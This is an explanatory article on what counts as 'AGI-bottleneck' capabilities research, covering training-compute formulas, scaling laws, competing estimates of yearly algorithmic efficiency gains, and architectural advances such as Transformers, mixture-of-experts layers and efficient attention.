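# AGI-bottleneck research and how far it shortens the path to transformative AI

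## What AGI-bottleneck work is

AGI-bottleneck work is research that directly removes a plausible obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The term comes from the debate about the risks of AI. Machine-learning researchers can use it when choosing a project to consider whether the work would bring transformative AI closer, and by how much. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nearly every machine-learning paper reports an improvement, but most of these improvements don't make transformative AI arrive any sooner.

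AGI-bottleneck work is capabilities work that "directly chips away at plausible bottlenecks for AGI". The sixth respondent in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* coined the term. For that survey, the career-advice organisation asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities, and it printed the eleven replies without names. The Portuguese translation, Hilton's *Conselhos anônimos* (2022), dates the survey to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The respondent thought the biggest category was work that makes it more efficient to train large models with an understanding of the world. The four ways to do this are better architectures (the layout of the network), better optimisers (the rules by which training adjusts the network), arithmetic with shorter and less precise numbers, and better hardware.

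The same answer gave two reasons to discount a project. The work may be hard for others to build on because it is specific to today's hardware, software or models. Or it may closely resemble what other people are already doing, so the field would soon have had the result anyway. Both reduce the project's counterfactual significance, which is how much earlier transformative AI arrives because somebody did the work. A large gain can have little counterfactual significance if three other groups were a month from the same result.

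The respondents disagreed about whether such work is wrong, but the definition doesn't depend on their answers. Understanding it requires some background on how developers train large models.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. No model can reach zero loss, because text is not fully predictable. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*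 (2024) describes the loss that remains because of this as the irreducible loss, or the entropy of natural text.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual way to estimate it. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so four more. Hence:

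training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of the network consists of parallel sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula counts only the 49 billion parameters used for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure is somewhat higher because the formula leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once.

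A scaling law relates loss to parameters, tokens and compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss falls as a power of each quantity, as long as the others are not in short supply. Doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5 per cent. When compute was allocated optimally, they fitted an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11 per cent, and a 5 per cent cut takes nearly three times the compute. These exponents are specific to their data and models, but the shape of the curve explains why training efficiency matters so much. Small cuts in loss take large and expensive increases in compute, so a method that reaches the same loss with less compute saves the developer money.

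*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) is a clear example. It compares two models trained on the same 4 trillion tokens. One was dense, so it used all 1.3 billion of its parameters on every token. The other was a mixture of experts, which also used 1.3 billion parameters per token but had 6.9 billion in total. The mixture of experts matched the dense model's final accuracy after about 500 billion tokens, one eighth of the total, so by the formula above it needed about one eighth of the training compute. It took more memory, however, because all 6.9 billion parameters had to be stored.

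*EMO* (2026) reports that its baseline mixture-of-experts model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, consistently beat OLMoE, an earlier open model of the same type trained on 5 trillion tokens of the same data. The paper attributes this to three small changes to the architecture. But the new model also has 14 billion parameters, about twice as many as OLMoE, so those changes probably do not account for all of the improvement.

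All of this concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training then shapes with examples, feedback or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

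Post-training can take very little compute by comparison. *Piccolo* (2026) describes a campaign of 647 training attempts on a 27-billion-parameter model that used at most about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming every chip ran at its reference peak speed. That is about 1/3,500 of the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Frontier developers, who train the most capable models of the day, surely use far more compute than that on post-training. They publish little about it, according to a post in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, so it is hard to establish how much more.

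### What "world understanding" means

We can expect a system trained only on prediction to learn some model of the world, because keeping track of what a text describes helps to predict what comes next. If a text breaks off in the middle of a chess game, for example, a system that keeps track of the board will predict the next word better than one that knows only which words tend to go together. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) claims only that prediction over sufficiently diverse data "may" teach a model about actions, dynamics and interactions.

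The best-known evidence that language models form internal models of the world comes from the board game Othello. *Beyond World Models* (2025) recounts how researchers trained a language model on the game and could read the state of the board at every move from the network's internal activity, using only a simple linear decoder. Later work found something similar for chess. Sceptics reply that such a model has learned a collection of rules of thumb rather than a coherent picture of the game. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes mixed results. Researchers have found game states and geographical coordinates inside language models, but also failures at tracking a changing situation and at causal reasoning over several steps. In *LLM world models are mental* (2025), the best model on a set of pulley problems, a November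 2024 version of GPT-4o, got 26.1 per cent right, and the models seemed to be counting pulleys rather than working out the forces. That version of GPT-4o is now old, so its score is poor evidence about current models.

*Beyond World Models* also notes that the term "world model" has no agreed definition. A researcher can still judge a project without one. In the sixth answer, world understanding is a property of the base model. For practical purposes, it is the broad knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining and can use on texts and problems it has not seen. Researchers track it through loss and through tests of knowledge and reasoning.

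### What falls outside the definition

The sixth respondent excluded most academic machine learning because it does not aim at things like cheaper training of large models with world understanding. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) is an interesting example of the excluded work. It describes training tiny two-layer networks to predict random walks on a graph. The loss followed a power law even though neither the walks nor the graph contained one. A better theory of scaling may eventually make large models cheaper to train, but that would take many more steps, and the definition covers only work that removes an obstacle directly.

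Applied work can improve training efficiency without being AGI-bottleneck work. *RecipeNet* (2026) presents a network that learns from recipes for making materials and trains about 18 per cent faster than its quickest transformer-based rival (the transformer is the architecture behind today's language models). A saving of that size would be valuable in a frontier pretraining run, but part of it comes from skipping fields left blank in the recipes, which ordinary text doesn't have.

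It is harder to decide whether fine-tuning belongs in the category. A base model continues text, which makes it awkward to use for answering questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, makes the same model far more useful. The sixth respondent accepted that this counts as capabilities work, but placed it outside the bottleneck category because it does not give the base model a noticeably better understanding of the world. That still seems right for training that makes a model polite and obedient, but less so for the post-training that teaches reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. The post in Epoch AI's newsletter lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on mathematics and science tests. The survey predates these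 models, and a researcher who applied the sixth respondent's answer literally in 2026 would leave some of the most consequential work in the field out of the bottleneck category.

Publicity and fundraising affect the date of transformative AI through money. The survey's first respondent described raising funds for an AI company, or creating hype around its results, as highly leveraged ways to increase capabilities. The sixth treated the effect on other people's spending as a separate question from the direct effect. RLHF is again a difficult case, because its effect on spending may have been large. In a LessWrong discussion, *how to talk about reasons why agi might not be near*, a commenter quotes the guess that RLHF research pushed on a "commercialization bottleneck" and thereby caused a huge rise in investment. If that guess is right, a technique that added almost nothing to base models'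 capabilities may have moved the date more than most improvements in architecture. It would still not be AGI-bottleneck work, but an estimate of a project's total effect has to include both its direct effect and its effect on investment.

### Three hard cases

**A faster attention kernel.** Attention is the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it, and a kernel is the low-level program that carries out an operation on a chip. A faster kernel can do the same arithmetic in less time. This raises utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, but doesn't reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given loss. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for this kind of tuning. Entrants may rearrange the work across chips and swap in code that does the same mathematics, but they must pass a check that the model still learns as before. The leaderboard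 lists tokens per second per chip and cost per million tokens.

A faster pretraining kernel counts as AGI-bottleneck work because developers pay for chip-hours, not FLOP. Kernel work is also discounted most heavily for being specific to today's hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) is an extreme case, describing the engineering that got one model to run well on one older type of AMD chip. That work is about running a finished model rather than training one, and little of it would carry over to a different chip or model.

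**A better evaluation.** Evaluations affect training because developers choose their recipes by test results, and a poor test will lead them to a poor recipe. In the pretraining runs of *ArchSpace* (2026), every recipe ended within 1 per cent of the lowest loss, and the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best score on downstream tasks, so selecting by loss alone will sometimes pick the wrong one. *No Second Run* (2026) measures how much a half-trained model would still gain from post-training. Its team stopped two pilot runs, at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and used such measurements to revise the recipe for the main run, which included a new mixture of web pages, code, mathematics, books and papers. An evaluation that guides pretraining in this way is AGI-bottleneck work. A benchmark that ranks finished models for the public counts only if developers start to use it to guide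 training, which its inventor has little control over.

By the measure of training efficiency, a cleaner dataset clearly counts as AGI-bottleneck work, because it reduces the compute needed for training. The sixth respondent's list does not mention data, though it ends in "etc.". FineWeb is a large public collection of web text, and FineWeb-Edu is a version filtered for educational content. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) projects that a model trained on plain FineWeb needs about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as one trained on FineWeb-Edu to reach the same scores on a set of tasks. This projection comes from fitted curves and holds for those tasks, and filtering for educational text naturally helps on tests that resemble schoolwork.

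DeepSeek reports a bigger jump at larger scale. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a base model with at most 16 billion active parameters performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion, and the company partly credits better selection of pretraining data. The post in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its author's view and not the organisation's, suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. A definition of AGI-bottleneck work that left out datasets would miss a great deal.

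### Why the list changes

Calling something a bottleneck is a claim that it limits progress now. Kaplan and colleagues used the word in this sense when they found that loss keeps falling as a model grows, as long as data and compute don't run short. If the data stay fixed while the model grows, the returns diminish, and finding better ways to add parameters is then the wrong thing to work on.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes how the best use of compute depends on which resource is scarce. When text is plentiful, compute is the constraint, and developers can follow the Chinchilla rule of increasing parameters and tokens together. When text runs out, they can repeat it, with almost no loss for up to four passes in one set of experiments, after which new data are worth more than new compute. A developer who expects millions of users will train a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla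 recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. A technique that gets more out of limited text is therefore worth little when text is plentiful, but a lot when it runs out.

The main obstacle also changes when researchers solve the current one. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), engineers first struggled to make mixture-of-experts models train and run reliably. Once they could, the main obstacle became how the models stored knowledge, since a few large experts tended to each learn the same common material.

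When 80,000 Hours ran its survey, language models typically read a few thousand tokens at a time, and the computation needed for attention over a million tokens limited few people. By 2026 DeepSeek was calling that computation a "prohibitive bottleneck" for models that reason at length. It redesigned attention, and at a million tokens its V4-Pro model needed 27 per cent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2. Much of this reduction comes when people use the model after training, so it falls outside the category that the sixth respondent thought was the largest.

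## How gains in training efficiency are measured

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an old method's training compute would have to grow to match a new method. For example, if an old training recipe reaches a certain loss with 10²⁴ FLOP and a new recipe reaches the same loss with half as much, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

If the developer uses the full 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe, the model will be as good as one trained with the old recipe on 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger number is the run's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method (here, the old recipe).

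Effective compute combines the growth in training compute and the gains from better methods into a single measure. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute spent on training grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. They estimated that better pretraining methods contributed another factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. But the 22,000 comes from extrapolating a yearly rate. No later model in their data matches an earlier one with as little as 1/10,000 of the compute, and they warn against concluding that today's methods could shrink a large model by anything like a factor of 22,000.

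### Lines through models of equal capability

The cleanest way to measure a gain is to train models with the old and new recipes at the same scale and compare them. Few people can afford to do this with large models, so most estimates come from models that developers have already released. For each model, the researcher needs a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute, since developers often keep the actual figure secret.

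One method is to choose a level of capability, find the first model that reached it, and then list each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. A line fitted to these models' training compute against release date gives the rate of improvement. If the line falls tenfold per year, training efficiency at that level improved 10x a year.

Aaron Scher used this method in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their compute and their scores on a composite of benchmarks, and drew a trend line for each of many capability levels. The median line showed a gain of 16x a year. The average, weighted by how much he trusted each level, was about 60x. He expected 20x for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

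Scher calls this catch-up progress, because it measures how little compute developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, because a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that trained the larger model, so distillation looks like an enormous gain. But the date of transformative AI depends on building something better than the best existing model, and distillation doesn't help with that.

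The lines also rest on very few points. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method to check their main results and got gains of anywhere from 2x to 400x a year, depending on the capability level. In one case they mention, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

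In image recognition too, the measured rate of progress depends on the accuracy threshold a researcher chooses. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how long it took for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy to halve. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy and 0.67 months at 88 per cent.

### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses all the models at once. The researcher chooses an equation that relates compute, capability and time, and fits its constants to the data. This makes better use of scarce data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the equation describes the real relationship.

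Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates efficiency gains with the equation L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the model's loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss, and the rest are constants. The paper multiplies N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a 2022 model is treated as larger and trained on more text than an identical model from 2016. It then fits the equation to the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Since compute is proportional to N × D, adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

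"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, using the preferred version of its equation, that training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval from about 1.8x to 6.3x. The ten best of around 90 versions tested together gave a similar median but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. When a developer needs less training text, the method can't separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of better text.

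Loss on a fixed text says little about newer models, whose developers put much of their effort into reasoning. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore built a capability scale out of 38 benchmarks and 179 models, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and b represents software quality. Estimating k requires families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's LLaMA, and their average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168) each year, which gives the headline figure of about 6x a year.

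This figure depends heavily on the slope, k. It is 4x using LLaMA 2 alone and 20x using LLaMA 3.1 alone, because LLaMA 3.1 gives a smaller k, meaning that added compute improves performance less and more of the improvement is attributed to better software. The full range is 1x to 50x. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20x, and a slope estimated from all models with known compute gave 2.7x. All of these are defensible ways to analyze the same data.

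Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the gains from better training methods using time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3x a year. By comparing different sizes of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, they found that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. At that rate, effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in methods, must have grown about 14x a year to produce the trend. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5x for better methods. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about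 2x to 37x.

### The yearly estimates

| Estimate | What it uses | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, on updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons | 3x (3.5x in the paper) | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores | 6x | 1x to 50x (across model families) |
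| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) | 2x to 200x (80%, around his guess of 20x) |
| Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter, 2026 | Judgement, all training compute | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

The 95 per cent intervals in the table describe statistical noise, assuming the equation is right, while the 80 per cent intervals describe what a person believes after allowing that the equation might be wrong. The upper limit for the 2024 study is much higher than in the original paper because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data.

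The five measurements are also not independent. Anson Ho was first author of two of the studies and wrote the newsletter post. Three of the studies use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and two take a slope from Llama 3.1. None of the measured rates is near zero, which is reassuring, but this overlap makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

Ho's guess of 10x is higher than most of the studies' estimates, partly because he includes post-training, for which there is hardly any public data. He says the number is rough and might change from day to day. He also makes a simpler comparison that needs little statistics. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Based on how scores rise with compute in older GPT models, he estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

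The difference between a gain of 3x a year and one of 10x a year matters a great deal for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. After five years, the lower rate makes a training run 243 times as effective, and the higher rate makes it 100,000 times as effective.

### When developers differ in software quality

In the 2024 equation, software quality depends only on the date, so a leading company and a university department count as equally good at training models in the same year. Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction.

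If the developers with the best software also train on the most text, their models have low loss for both reasons. The equation contains only the amount of text, so it attributes the whole improvement to text. The estimate then overstates the effect of text and understates software progress. The opposite error can also occur, because a developer with excellent software may be able to lead the market with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a bigger one. In that case, the estimate understates the effect of text and overstates software progress.

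Whitfill has some evidence for the second case. In controlled experiments, where the software stays the same, the exponent β that relates text to loss is about 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated exponential growth rate has β in its denominator, so if the experiments are right, that rate is about nine times too high. Taken at face value, this would turn 2.7x a year into about 1.1x a year.

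Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations in which software improved by 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was only 16.5 per cent when software quality and amount of text had a moderate positive correlation, and 93 per cent when the correlation was equally strong but negative. He adds that these estimates depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

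Anson Ho calls the objection to his own paper potentially devastating. The 2025 studies are less exposed to it because they estimate the effect of compute from models trained with the same recipe. Whitfill's own estimate using that approach was about 3.5x, so a ninefold correction is probably too large. But his estimate uses a different measure of performance and includes some post-training, so the comparison is not conclusive.

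### Different kinds of improvement in one figure

Even a sound estimate of the total gain would leave its components unknown. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the familiar figures mix several kinds of improvement, some of which can't go on multiplying year after year. He published this version in February 2026, after readers criticised an earlier one.

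**Core learning algorithms** are what most people think of as algorithmic progress, such as better network layouts, optimisers and tokenisers. Byrnes thinks these have brought less than 10x since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla rule. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes, and another 2x for changes that nobody has measured properly. The measurements come mostly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025). Byrnes notes that undoing the smaller changes one at a time did more harm than undoing the whole package at once, because the parts of each package suit each other. Multiplying gains from separate papers is therefore risky.

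Long-context methods let a model work with much longer texts. With the original transformer, long texts would have required so much memory that the chips would have been nearly idle. Byrnes thinks these methods are very important but doesn't know how to quantify them.

Hardware-specific optimisation, such as writing faster kernels, can produce large gains and sometimes takes almost no effort. Contestants in a public race to train a small GPT-2 model quickly once gained 9 per cent just by updating a software library. But the gains are limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent and a number can't take up less than one bit.

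Companies improve their training data by filtering out bad text, paying experts to write examples, and using large models to produce text for smaller ones. Byrnes thinks better data has certainly improved the best models, but mostly on benchmarks and in practical use. It makes much less difference to loss on a fixed text, which is what the 2024 study measured.

Byrnes classes RLHF, long reasoning, the ability to handle images, and tools as changes that aren't efficiency gains. A commenter objected that much of this can be measured as efficiency, since a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. By the definition of compute-equivalent gain, the commenter is right wherever a larger model could match the smaller one without that training. The newsletter post lists a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training techniques usually gave a compute-equivalent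 gain of 5x to 30x. Byrnes's category makes sense for skills that base models of any affordable size lack, because the ratio has no useful value there.

He attributes the 3x figure largely to how the 2024 study measured progress. In his account, a few old innovations save more compute as training runs grow, so a researcher can measure steady progress even if nobody invents anything new.

### Amodei's 4x and double counting

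Byrnes also disputes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei wrote that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", most of them small (about 1.2x), some medium (about 2x) and a few very large (about 10x). He guessed that the total was now perhaps 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000x, and he finds a gain that large unbelievable.

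A commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, and Byrnes changed his wording but not his view. The objection is reasonable, because in the same passage Amodei cites a rate of 1.68x a year from his team's 2020 paper and says that progress has probably sped up. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68x in 2020 to 4x in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120x. On the other hand, just three of Amodei's very large multipliers would together give 1,000x.

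Another criticism is that some gains are counted twice. Byrnes imagines that Anthropic trains a model at 60 per cent utilisation and then buys more chips. Passing data between chips is harder in the larger cluster, so utilisation falls to 40 per cent until engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers may record this as a multiplier of 1.5. If the company had doubled its chips, an outsider who counts chips would record twice the compute. Multiplying the two figures gives three times as much effective compute, although the company is computing only twice as fast as before.

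When a new chip can process numbers stored in fewer bits and engineers adapt the training to use them, the saving may be counted twice, once as better software and once as better hardware.

It isn't clear that Amodei made this mistake. He measures his multipliers in dollars and explicitly includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Restoring utilisation saves a company money, but it is not a compute-equivalent gain because the model still needs the same number of FLOP. A forecaster who multiplies 4x by the growth in the number of chips will probably overestimate effective compute.

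Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and finds it odd to lecture Amodei, who knows more about it than almost anyone. Most of the people who replied to him didn't say whether they had trained large models. One who had worked on such experiments, a co-author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, pointed out that the paper covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023. It leaves out newer attention methods, the Muon optimiser and reinforcement learning, all of which the co-author considers important. This weakens any argument that uses the paper to estimate the current rate of efficiency gains.

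Another commenter wrote that the field had produced more than 40 innovations, listed 15 that the paper hadn't tested, all from recent Chinese models, and claimed that Muon alone gave a gain of about 2x. Byrnes raised his estimate for core algorithms from 3–5x to 10x after such comments. But a long list of techniques doesn't prove a large total gain. The newsletter post quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

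The same commenter's figures on utilisation support Byrnes. Published training runs achieved 30 per cent in 2019, 46 per cent in 2022 and between 38 and 55 per cent in 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 achieved 39 per cent in 2025. Chips became much faster and clusters much larger over this period, so engineers had to do a lot of work just to keep utilisation where it was.

The commenter also compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two open families from 2023 to reach the same scores. The commenter took this as evidence of better algorithms at DeepMind. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either way, the older model had better software, which is hard to reconcile with an equation in which software quality depends only on the date.

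### The nanochat comparison

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that the researcher Andrej Karpathy built to be cheap to train. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 in total. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight newer chips and costs $73. The cost has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months.

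Byrnes suggests that the factor might break down like this:

6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

The split is Byrnes's guess. Only the 6 comes from a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown by 30 per cent a year. He chose the other three numbers to fit his account and multiply to the remaining factor of 100, but 10 × 2 × 5 would work equally well. The 8 for data is plausible, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on educational text from FineWeb-Edu. Byrnes says he didn't check any of this closely, and that anyone could download nanochat and run the experiments.

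If his split is roughly right, only the learning algorithm and the data reduced the FLOP needed for training. Together they account for a 40x reduction, or about 1.7x a year. Counting everything except hardware would still give only about 1.9x a year, lower than any central estimate in the table. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and some methods that save little at that size save far more in a large training run.

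## Architecture and gains that grow with scale

The Transformer is the best-documented example of a method that saves more compute as training runs get larger. Until about 2017, the usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory). The switch to the Transformer accounts for much of the progress researchers have measured since.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

An LSTM processes text one token at a time. It passes a fixed-length list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next, and any information it will use later has to fit in that list. At each token, it calculates how much of the old state to erase, how much new information to add, and how much of the updated state to use for its prediction.

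This makes training slow, because the network can't process the 500th token until it has finished the 499th. A modern chip can do many thousands of multiplications at once, but an LSTM splits the work into many small steps that must run in order. Training on many texts in parallel helps, but a text of n tokens still takes n consecutive steps.

A Transformer has no such state. In each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. If a text has "she" on its third page, the layer can put most of the weight on a name from the first page, and the name doesn't have to be preserved through a thousand updates of a state.

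None of these calculations has to wait for the result at another position in the same layer, and the whole training text is already available, so the chip can make a prediction at every position in a single pass. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the number of consecutive steps no longer depends on the length of the text, but the number of comparisons grows with its square, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. The speed advantage applies mainly to training, because a finished model writes its answer one token at a time, as an LSTM does.

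Sanderson and colleagues estimated the Transformer's compute saving from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The best English-to-French system of another type took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20x. A second comparison gave about 50x, but the other system was an ensemble of several models, which inflates its compute. Ho and colleagues' 2024 statistical model gave only about 7x, or roughly a fifth of all the progress they measured, on a logarithmic scale.

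### Mixture-of-experts layers

A Transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward networks usually hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and handles each token as follows:

1. A router, which is a small set of trained weights, computes a score for each expert from the token's vector.
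2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

The compute needed to process a token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, so that 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. If all its parameters were active, training would take about 27 times as much compute per token. But a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would probably be better, so the compute-equivalent gain should be less than 27x.

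The savings come with some engineering problems. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between them. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. At small scale, this overhead can cancel the savings. *DeepSeek-V4* describes balancing the load mostly without adding a penalty to the loss. In the first few layers, it replaces the learned router with a fixed rule that assigns experts based on the token's identity.

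Estimates of the training gain vary a lot. Sanderson and colleagues cite a test in which Google's Switch Transformer trained about 7 times faster than a dense model with the same compute per token, and another in which a DeepSeek model matched LLaMA 2 7B with 40 per cent of the compute, a gain of 2.5x. The research organisation Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP from one paper and 20x at 10²⁰ from another. In both papers the gain kept growing with compute, but at different rates.

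### Attention that needs less memory or computation

While a Transformer generates an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token. Each layer has several attention heads, which run the attention calculation in parallel with different weights, and in the original design every head has its own keys and values.

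Multi-query attention uses one set of keys and values for all attention heads. Grouped-query attention is a compromise that uses one set for each small group of heads. In the test that Sanderson and colleagues cite, multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Training time per token fell only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds, so the compute-equivalent gain in training was about 1x.

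Latent attention stores one short vector per token, from which each head can reconstruct its own keys and values. DeepSeek used it in V3, and Moonshot in the trillion-parameter model described in *Kimi K2* (2025).

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. In an early version, the number of comparisons per token grew with the square root of the text's length, so at a million tokens each one needed on the order of a thousand comparisons instead of up to a million. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 4.8x or more. They doubled the ratio of time per training step (1.33 to 0.55) because the model used for comparison had twice as many parameters. A larger model's steps already take longer, so the doubling probably counts the same saving twice, and the gain without it is 2.4x.

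DeepSeek-V4 combines two versions of the idea. Some layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into one entry and attend only to the most relevant entries and a short window of recent, unmerged tokens. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry but attend to all the entries. DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the KV cache that V3.2 needed.

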